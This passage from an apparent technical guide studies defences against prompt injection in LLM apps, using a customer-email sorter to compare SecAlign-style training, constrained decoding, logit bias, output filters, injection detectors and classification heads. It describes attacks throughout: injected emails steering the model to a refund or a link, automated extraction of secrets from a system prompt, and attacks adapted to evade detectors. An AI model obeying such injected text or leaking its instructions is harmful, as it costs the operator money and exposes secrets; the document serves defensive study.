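Meta SecAlign changes SecAlign's training examples in two ways. It puts about half of the injected instructions at the start of the data, so that the model can't succeed by always ignoring the last instruction. It also uses wanted and unwanted responses that the model itself generates before the defensive training. SecAlign had used responses written by an older OpenAI model, so part of its training went into imitating that model's style. The table compares the results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct under static attacks.

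| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed under attack | 43.4% | 7.9% | 79.5% |
| AgentDojo, clean tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP (web navigation), clean tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| MMLU, correct answers | 86.3% | 85.8% | 85.9% |

Both changes were necessary. The agent completed only 15.5% of clean AgentDojo tasks when training used either varied positions or the model's own responses, but not both.

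Chen and colleagues report that Meta SecAlign's largest loss on eight tests of usefulness was 2.7 percentage points, on WASP. That is one of WASP's 37 clean tasks, and a test this small could easily miss a moderate loss. Meta SecAlign also had an unusual gain in AgentDojo completion. The undefended model often failed to produce a working tool call or repeated itself, and the researchers don't know why the training fixed this. On three other models, Meta SecAlign lowered AgentDojo completion by one or two points.

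A test of general knowledge such as MMLU can miss the damage. SecAlign lost half a point on MMLU while losing most of its ability to act as an agent. An average over several tests can also hide the damage. Chen and colleagues plot an average of the eight tests weighted by the number of examples, and the two agent tests supply only 134 of the roughly 43,000 examples. SecAlign's collapse on AgentDojo would lower such an average by about 0.1 points.

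One of their additional tests is similar to the customer's refund request. They put 804 command sentences in the data and asked the model to rewrite each one more clearly. A judge model rated the rewrites correct 19.8% of the time for the undefended model, which often followed the command instead, and 78.9% of the time for Meta SecAlign. This is good evidence that the training improved how the model handles commands as data and did not simply teach it to avoid them.

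Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5-Mini's score on harmless requests that look forbidden rose from 79% to 100% after training on IH-Challenge, but these test requests closely resembled the training examples. On a similar test built from TensorTrust, the score went from 91% to 90%. Scores on science and maths exams held steady. In ordinary conversation, however, the model's answers beat those of OpenAI's older model o1 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

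None of these results shows what happens when an agent needs to follow an instruction in untrusted data. A checkout page may tell the shopper to log in first, and an agent that ignores this can't finish the purchase. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that existing tests rarely contain such helpful instructions. They also found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. Their test has 60 tasks, averaging about seven steps, that require the agent both to follow helpful instructions and to change its plan. It also has 560 cases that include an attack. They tried ten defences of various kinds and concluded that almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

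More varied training examples would not fully solve this problem for Meta SecAlign, because it is designed on the assumption that external content contains no instructions the agent should follow. OpenAI's hierarchy allows such instructions, but the model then has to determine which of them conflict with more privileged ones. The email sorter's developer can adopt the stricter rule without making the sorter less useful, because no email contains an instruction that the sorter should carry out.

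## What does a fixed list of allowed outputs guarantee?

The email sorter has only four valid answers, so its developer can restrict the model's outputs as well as train it to ignore injected instructions. The four labels form a label set, the finite list of answers that a program accepts from the model. Constrained decoding enforces this list while the model generates its answer, and it requires no further training. At each step, code outside the model rules out every next token that cannot lead to an allowed label, and the program picks from the remaining tokens.

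### One token at a time

*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) describes a loop that most implementations share. Code called a checker tracks the text generated so far and works out which tokens are allowed next. The model computes its logits as usual. The program then blocks every token that isn't allowed and picks one of the rest. The loop repeats until the program picks the token that ends the text.

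To block a token, the code sets its logit to minus infinity, as Together AI's *Structured outputs* explains. Softmax then gives the token a probability of exactly zero, whereas a large but finite penalty would leave it a small chance. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, express the result as a formula, which in simplified notation is

p_C(t) = p(t) / Z if token t is allowed, and 0 if it is not

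Here p(t) is the probability the model gives to token t, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose that each of the sorter's labels consists of two tokens: "bill" and "ing", "ref" and "und", "tech" and "nical", "sp" and "am". The model reads Dana's original email, which contains no attack, and gives these invented probabilities for the first token:

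| First token | Model's probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| bill | 30% | 40% |
| ref | 36% | 48% |
| tech | 6% | 8% |
| sp | 3% | 4% |
| All others | 25% | 0% |

If the program picks "ref", the only label still possible is "refund". The checker therefore allows only "und", and then only the token that ends the text. It does so even if the model was about to write "refer this to the billing team" and gave "und" a probability of just 25%. The restriction raises the probability of "refund" from 9% (36% × 25%) to 48%.

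The jump occurs because the code rescales each token's probability without accounting for how likely the rest of the word is. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that aim to rescale the probabilities of whole outputs instead. If the second token of all the other labels is certain, rescaling this way would give "billing" 62.5% and "refund" about 19%. An exact calculation is impractical for most formats, but a program with four labels can compute the probability of each one.

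A simpler solution is to use one-token codes. The developer asks the model to answer A for billing, B for refund, C for technical or D for spam, so the program blocks and rescales only once. In the next example, Dana's altered email asks for a refund and tells the model to reply with a web link. The logits are again invented.

| Token | Logit | Probability, unrestricted | Probability, constrained |
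|---|---|---|---|
| A (billing) | 4 | 0.6% | 12% |
| B (refund) | 6 | 4.7% | 87% |
| C (technical) | 1 | under 0.1% | 0.6% |
| D (spam) | 0 | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Start of a web link | 9 | 94.6% | 0% |

The link has become impossible, but B is still about seven times as likely as A, just as it was without the restriction.

### The guarantee

If L is the label set and F(x) is the answer that the program receives for input x, constrained decoding guarantees that

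F(x) ∈ L for every input x

The checker uses only the list and the text generated so far, so nothing in an email can change which labels it allows. As with a comparison in ordinary code, this guarantee does not depend on how the model was trained or how much access the attacker has.

The guarantee does not cover which label the model chooses, so an allowed output can still be wrong. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) shows this with ordinary programming errors. The researchers had models write requests to online services and used each service's published specification to restrict the output. Illegal addresses, methods and arguments fell to zero, and the models wrote more correct requests on average. When the researchers also added extracts from the specification to the prompt, illegal requests stayed at zero, but several models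 wrote fewer correct requests than they had with neither the restriction nor the extracts.

### A limit on the loss

A restriction on outputs also limits the damage, provided that each output has a known maximum cost. Let c(ℓ) be the most the company can lose when its program acts on label ℓ. For n malicious emails x_1 to x_n,

total loss = Σ_i c(F(x_i)) ≤ n × max_{ℓ ∈ L} c(ℓ)

Every answer F(x_i) is in the label set, so no email can cost more than the most expensive label. If that label is "refund" and each refund costs $50, then 100 malicious emails cost at most $5,000, even if every attack succeeds.

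Suppose the developer also fine-tunes the model, and tests show an attack success rate of 5%. The expected loss from 100 emails is then 100 × 0.05 × $50 = $250. The tests don't guarantee this figure, because an attacker who finds a more effective text can push the loss back up to $5,000. Even if the 5% is accurate and the attempts are independent, there is about a 3% chance that ten or more succeed and the company loses at least $500.

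The maximum loss grows with the number of emails, which the attacker controls. The developer can cap the loss from refunds in the payment code. For example, allowing no more than ten automatic refunds a day keeps that loss to $500 a day. The calculation also needs a realistic cost for every label. If a genuine complaint sent to the spam folder can cost the company $200, then "spam" is the most costly label, and the maximum loss for 100 emails is $20,000.

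### What the guarantee depends on

Small changes to the program can remove the protection, even if constrained decoding continues to work as designed.

| Condition | A change to the email sorter that would break it |
|---|---|
| The developer writes the list in advance | The program adds a label for every product that the email mentions |
| The answer has no free-text field | The model returns a label and a sentence explaining it |
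| Every label is safe to act on | "Refund" pays whatever amount the customer requests |
| The program handles errors safely | The program treats an unfinished answer as "refund" |
| The restriction covers everything the model can do or show | The model can send emails before it picks a label, or staff see its unrestricted reasoning |

Developers can easily allow free text by accident, because they often use constrained decoding to produce records with several fields. These records are usually written in JSON, which gives each value a name, and a schema defines the fields and their permitted values. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises that the model will always follow the developer's schema and never invent a value outside a fixed list. But a schema can also include a field that accepts any text. In one schema that Nguyen and colleagues used, the answer had to be a whole number within a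 set range, but a field called "reason" could hold any string. An attacker could get a link or a false statement into such a field without breaking the schema.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the output is guaranteed to match the schema only if the model doesn't refuse the request and the response isn't cut off. The service reports both cases, so the developer's code can detect them. In either case, the safe choice for the email sorter is to pass the email to a member of staff. OpenAI's older JSON mode, unlike this feature, does not guarantee that the output follows a particular schema.

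Incomplete outputs are common enough to matter. Lee and colleagues found that about 96% of JSON outputs were valid with constrained decoding on. Nguyen and colleagues tested nine models on school maths problems and had them write their reasoning inside the JSON. Between 88% and 100% of the constrained outputs were usable, depending on the model. The others probably hit the 600-token limit. When the models reasoned freely and a separate step restricted only the short answer, every output was usable. A one-token answer is even less likely to be incomplete.

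### Checking the answer afterwards

Comparing the model's finished answer with the list gives the same guarantee without constrained decoding. The two approaches handle answers outside the list differently. In the example with the web link, an unrestricted model would start a link about 95% of the time, and the check would then send the email to staff. Constrained decoding turns most of those cases into refunds. This prevents the link but also removes a sign that something is wrong with the email.

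A developer who can see the model's probabilities can keep this warning by recording Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens before rescaling. Z is only 5% in the example, and the program could send any email with such a low Z to staff. This check doesn't catch an attacker who asks only for the label "refund", because the model would then give an allowed answer even without the restriction.

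The check should reject an unlisted answer rather than try to repair it. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on security logs, which record network activity and contain text that attackers can write. Their code forced each finished answer into one of three labels, "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". No free text could get through, but up to 33% of malicious entries were still labeled "benign".

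Using both constrained decoding and a comparison against the list in the developer's own code makes sense when the model runs on a vendor's service. The vendor's computers perform the constrained decoding, and the developer usually cannot inspect the vendor's code. OpenAI's guide tells developers that they no longer need to validate the format of responses. Skipping validation may be convenient, but the developer's own comparison keeps the guarantee independent of the vendor.

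### Searching the output for secrets

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026) compared a check on the output with defences that act earlier. They put three invented secrets, including an access token, in the developer's instructions to a chatbot, and an automated attacker tried to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five that revealed the most, and revised its approach for up to 500 rounds. Both the chatbot and the attacker ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. That model is several generations older than Gemini 4 Argon.

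The researchers scored each response from 0 to 1. A complete secret added 0.30, the chatbot's name added 0.10, and a passage of at least seven words copied from the instructions added 0.05. For each of the nine configurations, the table gives the round in which the score first reached 0.9, which normally requires all three secrets.

| Defence | Round of the first score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| None | Within the first 25 |
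| Filtering the user's messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags around the user's message | 84 |
| A written order of priority for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the message | 277 |
| Output filtering | Never |
| All of these defences combined | Never |
| All combined except output filtering | Never |

Only the two configurations with output filtering had no leaks of any kind. The filter is ordinary application code that blocks a response if it contains text from the developer's instructions. Deep and colleagues ran each configuration three more times and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000. Without the filter, the combined defences leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks. The highest score among these leaks was 0.10, so none of the responses contained a complete secret.

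The perfect result depends partly on how leaks were measured. The filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text, so the filter blocked the same kind of leak that the scoring program could detect. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a secret that was encoded, or spelled out one character at a time, could escape both. The test shows that the filter stops exact copies, but it can't show that no secrets leaked in other forms. It also covered only single messages, not longer conversations. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing and that the paper recommends. The order of priority in the test was a written instruction, so its failure is not evidence about models fine-tuned by methods such as SecAlign.

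An output filter allows everything except what it is set to block, so it has to catch every one of the countless ways to express a secret. With a label set, the model can give only the listed answers, and the developer doesn't have to predict how an attacker might disguise a secret. The email sorter has four possible answers, so a single answer carries at most 2 bits of information, too little to contain an access token in any encoding. A chatbot can't work with only four answers, so its developer may have to settle for a filter and keep secrets out of the prompt altogether, as Deep and colleagues advise.

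### Does the restriction make answers worse?

Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding need not lower accuracy. Let P(y*) be the probability that an unrestricted model gives the correct answer y*, and let Z* be the product of the values of Z at each step of that answer. Under constrained decoding, the probability becomes

P_C(y*) = P(y*) / Z*

Z* is at most 1, so the correct answer is at least as likely as before. The proof assumes the same prompt, the same earlier reasoning, and a correct answer that is on the list. A job application sent to the email sorter violates the last assumption because none of the four labels fits it. A fifth label for forwarding emails to staff would solve this.

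The proof also treats an unusable answer and a wrong label as equally bad. In the example with two-token labels, the probability of the correct answer, "billing", rose from 30% to 40%, as the formula predicts, but the probability of "refund" rose from 9% to 48%. An unusable answer takes a few minutes of a staff member's time, while a wrong refund costs $50. A developer should therefore consider the harm each kind of error does as well as the accuracy.

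In simple classification, limiting a model's output to a fixed list has very little measured effect on accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues had four small models judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, limiting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points when the prompt asked for "positive" or "negative" but the code allowed only other words, such as "enjoyable" and "disappointing". The prompt and the list should therefore use the same labels. If the list contains only the letters A to D, the prompt has to explain what each letter means.

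Performance can drop more on harder tasks, though mostly because the prompt requests a format rather than because the output is restricted. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on maths, science, logic puzzles and writing, with answers in four formats. To separate the two causes, they compared a prompt that only requested a format with the same prompt plus constrained decoding. They found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of six openly available models, three reasoning tasks and four formats. The prompt alone produced the effect in 36 of these, and the other three showed it only with constrained decoding. On average, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and restricting the output lowered it by 1.6 points.

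Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt requested a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on maths when the code forced its answers into XML, another format for structured data. It wrote placeholders instead of doing the calculations. It didn't have this problem with JSON, so a developer should test the exact combination of model and format.

The software that applies the restriction can also reduce accuracy. For example, a model may prefer a token that combines a space with a quotation mark, while a crude checker accepts the two characters only as separate tokens. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' test on school maths problems, such a checker reduced the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 41.5% to 30.8%. With a checker that allowed every valid way of dividing the text into tokens, accuracy was 41.8%.

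### Reasoning before the restriction

A short list of answers has a more basic drawback if it leaves the model no room to reason. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token. It can work through a longer problem by writing down intermediate steps, but not if its answer must be a single token. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limits the problems a model can solve. For example, no model of the standard design can decide in a single step whether a network of one-way links, of any size, contains a route between two points. This result assumes that two classes of problems are different, as most computer scientists believe. Sorting an email by topic rarely needs many steps, but applying a refund policy with several conditions might.

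The remedy is to let the model reason freely and restrict only the final answer. In CRANE, a method from Banerjee and colleagues, the model writes a marker when it is ready to answer, and constrained decoding applies from there until a closing marker. On a set of maths problems, one model with 7 billion weights scored 38% with this method, compared with 29% when its whole output was restricted and 29% when it reasoned without any restriction.

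Lee and colleagues tested two other ways to separate reasoning from formatting. In the first, the model answers in ordinary text, and a second request converts the answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two, but used about twice as many tokens. In the second, the model reasons in a hidden section before it answers. This improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11.

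Letting the model reason freely before it chooses a label gives an injected instruction more text to influence, and diverted reasoning can lead to the wrong label. The reasoning can also contain anything the attacker wants, including a link. To keep the guarantee, the email sorter must read only the restricted part of the output and discard the rest without showing it to anyone or passing it to other software. If the model runs out of tokens before it reaches a label, the email goes to a member of staff.

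## What does logit bias add, and how can it fail?

A fixed label list prevents the email sorter from giving a fifth answer, but it treats all four labels alike. A wrong "refund" costs much more than a wrong "billing", and the developer can treat the two differently with logit bias, a number that the program adds to a chosen token's logit before picking the next token. Some developers also use logit bias instead of constrained decoding to keep answers on the list, though it is less reliable for this.

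If z_i is the logit of token i and b_i is its bias, which is zero for most tokens, the softmax formula becomes

p_i = exp(z_i + b_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j + b_j)

For a token t with bias b and a token u without any, dividing one probability by the other gives

p_t / p_u = e^b × exp(z_t − z_u)

The bias therefore multiplies the odds of token t against every unbiased token by e^b. A bias of +1 multiplies them by about 2.7, and a bias of −3 divides them by about 20. If two tokens have the same bias, the odds between them don't change.

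The formula fits an example from *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* by Latitude, which makes the text game AI Dungeon. When Latitude asked GPT-3 for the capital of France, the token " Paris" had a probability of 41%. With a bias of −1 on that token, the formula predicts 20.6%. The actual probability was 20.1%, and " Paris" was still the most likely token.

### Keeping answers on the list

A finite logit bias makes answers outside the list less likely, but a strong enough injection can overcome it. Suppose the sorter uses the one-token codes A to D, and an injection makes the first token of a web link 1,000 times as likely as B, the code for a refund, before any bias is applied. If the developer gives each code a bias of +5, B's odds against the link's first token improve by a factor of about 148, but that token is still about 6.7 times as likely as B.

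Developers can use much larger numbers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, gives a range of −100 to 100 and states that values near either end should ban a token or force its selection. A bias of +100 changes the odds by a factor of about 3 × 10^43, so the link's logit would have to be more than 100 above B's to overcome it. Logits normally differ by far less, so the bias works as a ban in practice, but only while the model behaves as usual. Constrained decoding gives the link a logit of minus infinity, which no injection can overcome. A developer who uses logit bias should therefore still compare the finished answer with the list in ordinary code.

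Lowering the logit of every token outside the list is usually impractical. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but its service accepted biases for at most 300 of them when Latitude described it.

An equal bias on all four codes doesn't protect against an injection that asks for a refund, because it leaves the odds between the codes unchanged. A low total probability for the allowed tokens would be a warning sign, but a large bias can hide it. In Latitude's example, the probabilities GPT-3 returned already included the bias. With +100 on every code, a service that works this way would return a total of nearly 100%, even for an email that had pushed the model towards a web link.

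### Tokens and spellings

A bias applies to a token, but a model can often write the same word with different tokens. When Latitude set the bias on " Paris" to −10, GPT-3 wrote "paris", using the tokens " par" and "is". Latitude then lowered the bias on " par" as well, and the model answered that France is a country.

The space before " Paris" matters because GPT-3's vocabulary has one token for the word with a leading space and another for the word without it. Latitude faced this problem when it let AI Dungeon players ban words from their stories. It found that " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly" were each a single token, and gave each a bias of −100. The remaining form, "suddenly" without a space, takes more than one token. For such forms, Latitude made the first token less likely, which could also block acceptable words that begin with it.

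The email sorter has the same problem if its code ignores spaces and capital letters when it reads the answer. The code would then pay the customer whether the model wrote " refund", "refund" or "Refund", and a negative bias on one would leave the others available. The developer can make the code accept only one exact spelling and send all others to a member of staff.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to misdiagnose. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logitbias not working properly for chatcompletions api*, sharkcat reported an error at +100 and no effect at −100. Another user suggested setting the token for "AI" to −100 and asking the model to introduce itself, reasoning that if the word appeared, the setting was broken. But the model would probably write "AI" with a leading space, which is a different token, so the word could appear even if the setting worked.

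Logit bias can also fail when labels have several tokens, because the service adds the same bias at every step, regardless of what the model has already written. In *Is there a way to assign a logit bias to words*, Nicholas wanted a model to choose between labels such as "Alarms_1" and "Restaurant_2". He raised the bias on the tokens "1" and "2", and the model mostly answered "Restaurant_1", which was not a valid label. The checker in constrained decoding would have allowed only "2" after "Restaurant_". Nicholas would have preferred to compare the probabilities of the complete labels, but another user doubted that OpenAI's service could provide them.

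Even with one-token codes, the program has to stop the model after the first token. The bias applies to every token, so at +100 the model would otherwise write one code after another until it reached its length limit. A limit of one token solves this for a model that answers immediately. But OpenAI counts reasoning tokens towards the limit, so a model that reasons before it answers could reach the limit without giving a code.

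### Making refunds harder to reach

Logit bias is more useful for making it harder for an injection to produce a costly label. In the next example, a customer asks about a bill, and an injection in the email raises the logit of "refund" to 5.5. The developer can give "refund" a bias of −3. The last column shows what happens if a stronger injection raises the logit to 8. The numbers are invented, and each label is again a single token.

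| Label | Logit | Probability without bias | Probability with bias | Stronger injection, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 4 | 18% | 73% | 26% |
| refund | 5.5 | 80% | 16% | 70% |
| technical | 2 | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| spam | 0 | 0.3% | 1% | 0.5% |

The bias defeats the first injection, because "billing" becomes the most likely label and a staff member reads the email. The stronger injection still gets the refund. The attacker now has to raise the logit of "refund" above 7 instead of 4, but can also lower the logit of "billing", since only the difference between the two matters. A bias makes the attack harder by a fixed amount, but it does not limit how far an injection can move the logits.

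The program must also pick the most probable label every time. If it draws at random instead, the first injection still has a 16% chance of success each time the attacker sends it.

### A shifted decision threshold

With a bias of −3, the program picks "refund" only if

z_refund − z_k > 3 for every other label k

A difference of 3 between logits means that one label is about 20 times as likely as the other. The program therefore pays only when the unbiased model gives "refund" more than 20 times the probability of any other label. If the sorter had two labels, "refund" would need a probability of over 95%, compared with 50% without the bias. The bias raises the decision threshold, the score at which the program acts, but doesn't make the model better at distinguishing a genuine request from an injection.

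Genuine requests have to pass the same threshold. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the logits are 6 for "refund", 4 for "billing", 2 for "technical" and 0 for "spam". The unbiased model gives "refund" a probability of 86%. With the bias, "refund" falls to 24% and "billing" rises to 66%, so the program files the email under billing. The program would misfile any genuine refund request in which the logit for "refund" is less than 3 above the next highest.

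This mistake does little harm if the next label is "billing", because a staff member will see the request, but nobody will see it if the next label is "spam". A developer who can read the model's probabilities can avoid this by setting the threshold in ordinary code. The code pays the refund if "refund" is more than 20 times as likely as the next label, and sends the email to staff if "refund" leads by less.

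The size of the bias should depend on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the probability that a refund is justified, and let h be the cost of failing to pay a justified refund automatically. For a wrong refund that costs $50, paying is the cheaper choice when

(1 − q) × 50 < q × h, or q / (1 − q) > 50 / h

A threshold of 20 to 1 therefore makes sense if h is $2.50. This calculation works for honest emails if the model's probabilities are accurate, but an injection can raise the probability of "refund" without making the refund any more justified. The developer can count how many past refund requests a bias of −3 would have misfiled, but not how many future injections it would stop.

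### Asking a model whether there is an attack

A developer can also use a threshold to decide whether an input contains an attack. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested such a detector at Google DeepMind. They gave the prompt to a separate language model and asked whether it contained an injection. The detector raised an alarm if "yes" was a more probable answer than "no".

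The researchers used the detector with early versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. With Pro, it flagged 96% to 98% of the attacks, depending on the attack method, but also 31.1% of harmless inputs. With Flash, it flagged 64% to 89% of the attacks and 82.1% of the harmless inputs, so it barely distinguished attacks from harmless inputs. The harmless inputs came from 1,000 spam emails that contained no injections. The detector in most of the experiments was ShieldGemma, a model that recognises unsafe content. Shi and colleagues think that spam resembled the material ShieldGemma had learned to flag.

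They suggest choosing a threshold that produces an acceptable rate of false alarms, but did not test this. Such a threshold would have the same effect as a negative bias on "yes", and the detector would miss more attacks. The Flash results suggest that the threshold was not the only problem, since the detector flagged harmless inputs about as often as attacks.

The detector did better in a later test on Gemini 2.0, in which attackers tried to extract a passport number through a calendar tool. Without a defence, three automated attacks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the detector, the most effective one succeeded about 15% of the time. The false-alarm figures come from the older models, so they don't show how many harmless inputs the detector would have blocked in this test.

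Shi and colleagues also warn that an injection could divert the detector, because it reads the untrusted data. The best adaptive attack succeeded 3% of the time against another detector they tested, which sees only the user's request and the action the model proposes. This design works when the attacker wants something clearly different from the user's request, such as sending an email when the user asked for a summary. It would not help the email sorter, because "refund" is a plausible answer to the developer's instruction whatever the email contains.

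Using a model's probabilities this way is an older idea. Soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Aligned AI proposed having a second language model decide whether each prompt was safe to send to the chatbot, answering yes or no and then explaining its decision. A commenter called Anon User suggested reading the probability that the first word was "Yes" and comparing it with a safety threshold, which the operator could make stricter. Another commenter, Julian Bradshaw, had tried asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The same question produced 90% "no" on one attempt and 100% "yes" on the next.

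The proposal mainly targeted jailbreaks, and nobody in the discussion reported testing the threshold. The original version blocked harmless requests, including one to retell *Beowulf* as a theme song, and several commenters got it to approve harmful ones. Aligned AI had estimated a 95% chance that someone would break the exact method within a week.

### Which services still offer these settings?

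In October 2026, OpenAI still documented logit bias for its chat interface, which could also return the log probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position. But support depends on the model, and newer reasoning models offer less. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can get token probabilities from these models only if they turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow this.

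| Service and model | Logit bias | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chat interface in general | −100 to 100, if the model supports it | Up to 20 per position, if the model supports them |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not on the list of unsupported settings | Unavailable |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Not on the list of unsupported settings | Only with reasoning off |
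| Microsoft Azure, reasoning models (July 2025) | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Developers should test logit bias on the exact model they plan to use, because a setting may not work even if it isn't listed as unsupported. Microsoft listed logit bias as unsupported for the reasoning models it offered on Azure in 2025, although its general Azure reference gives the same range of values as OpenAI's. Support for logit bias and for returning probabilities can also differ. In the forum discussion *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reported that a chat version of GPT-5 accepted a logit bias but did not return probabilities. OpenAI later scheduled that model to shut down in July 2026.

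OpenAI also tells developers to remove the temperature setting when a GPT-6 model reasons, so they can't set it to zero to make the model always pick its most probable token. As a result, even if the model accepts a bias of −3 on "refund", an injection that the bias should defeat may sometimes succeed by chance.

The GPT-6 models still support OpenAI's Structured Outputs, so a developer can restrict answers to a fixed list without using logit bias. Setting a threshold for refunds is harder when the service hides the probabilities. The developer could request many answers to the same email and count how often "refund" appears, but this would cost many times as much and give only an estimate of the probability. With an open model on the company's own computers, the program can read every logit, block tokens completely and apply any threshold.

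## Does a classification head remove the weakness?

Instead of blocking tokens, a developer who runs an open model can replace the part that writes text with a classification head, a small trained layer that gives one score per label. The email sorter would then read an email and return only four probabilities.

### From an email to four scores

A language model turns every token into a list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. After the last layer, the list for the final token can reflect the whole input, because each token's list draws on all the tokens before it. Call this list h, and let d be the number of entries in it. In the design that Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) describe in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, the head computes

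p = softmax(Wh + c)

Here W is a table of weights with one row per label, and c holds one number per label. To score a label, the head multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight in the label's row, sums the products, and adds the label's number from c. With four labels and d = 4,096, W has 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 weights, a tiny share of the billions in the model.

In this invented example, h has only two entries and c is zero. Dana's original email gives h = (1, 0), and the attacker's added sentence changes it to (1, 1).

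| Label | Row of W | Score, original email | Probability | Score, altered email | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing | (4, 0) | 4 | 83% | 4 | 12% |
| refund | (2, 4) | 2 | 11% | 6 | 87% |
| technical | (1, 0) | 1 | 4% | 1 | 1% |
| spam | (0, 0) | 0 | 2% | 0 | under 1% |

These are the same probabilities as in the first example of the email sorter, where the model wrote its answer as a token. W did not change, and the attacker had no access to it. The added sentence changed the probabilities by changing h.

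### The same form as four label tokens

The match is not a coincidence, since an ordinary language model ends with a layer of the same kind. Its table, the unembedding matrix U, has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits are Uh. Suppose that the sorter answers with the one-token codes A to D and that constrained decoding blocks all other tokens. Only four rows of U then matter. If U_L is the table of those four rows and b holds any logit biases, the probabilities are

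p = softmax(U_L h + b)

This is the head's formula with W = U_L and c = b. A developer could copy the four rows into a head and get exactly the same probabilities for the same input. An injection changes h, which a logit bias doesn't affect because it only changes c.

A classification head therefore gives the same guarantee on the output as a fixed label list. The head makes that guarantee harder to lose by accident, because it has no alternative spellings, unfinished answers or free-text fields.

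Any difference in resistance must come from the training and from what the model reads. A model that answers with letters needs a written instruction explaining what A, B, C and D mean. With a head, training stores the meaning of the labels in the weights, so the email can be the whole input. The input then contains no developer instruction for an injection to replace, as with Jatmo's single-task models. But h still depends on every word of the email, so an attacker can mislead this classifier like any other.

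### Training the head or the whole model

Freezing the language model and training only W and c takes less computation. The frozen model converts an email into the same h as before, including whatever an injection adds to h. In the example, training could make the head less sensitive to the injection by lowering the 4 in the row for "refund". But if genuine refund requests also raise the second entry of h, the head would then miss them. Training the language model as well can change h so that the head can distinguish injections from genuine requests.

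On ordinary inputs, it may matter little whether the model is frozen or some added weights are trained along with the head. Yousefiramandi and Cooney put a classification head on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and sorted patents into categories. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed labels and wrong ones. On a private set with five labels, the best score was 0.865 with the model frozen and 0.848 when they also trained a small set of added weights. On a public set with 14 categories, the best scores were 0.833 with the model frozen and 0.871 with the added weights. They did not test either version against attacks.

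They also compared models with a classification head to models fine-tuned to write the label. On a set of news articles with four topics, every version of both kinds scored between 0.91 and 0.93 except one small model with a head, which failed to train and scored 0.24, about as well as guessing. When models wrote the label, the required format affected their scores. On the private patent set, Mistral 7B scored 0.75 when it had to give a letter with the label's name and 0.85 when it had to give a JSON list.

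He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *GenCLS++* that a head wastes some of what a model has learned, because the head's weights start as random numbers. Adding a fifth label also means changing and retraining the head, whereas a model that writes its answers can accept a new label more easily. But the researchers also found that models classified better when they answered directly than when they reasoned first, so a head may lose little on simple classification by leaving no room for written reasoning.

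No published study seems to have tested the same model with a classification head and with a written label against the same injections. *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the nearest figures. Injections hijacked a ready-made classifier in 30% of cases, and two language models whose answers were read from option letters in 15% and 18%. These were three different models, and nobody had trained the classifier for the task, so the gap is weak evidence about heads in general.

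### Attacks on classifiers of different sizes

Text can change h without being a command. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) replaced the unembedding matrix with a classification head in two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a single task, such as recognising spam emails or favourable film reviews. On ordinary emails, the smallest and largest models in each family identified spam correctly at least 98% of the time.

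The main attack was GCG, the search that uses a model's weights. It added ten tokens to the end of each input, optimised separately for each one. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. All the classification tasks had two labels, so any wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted. An attacker targeting the email sorter would have to make it output "refund", not just any label other than "billing".

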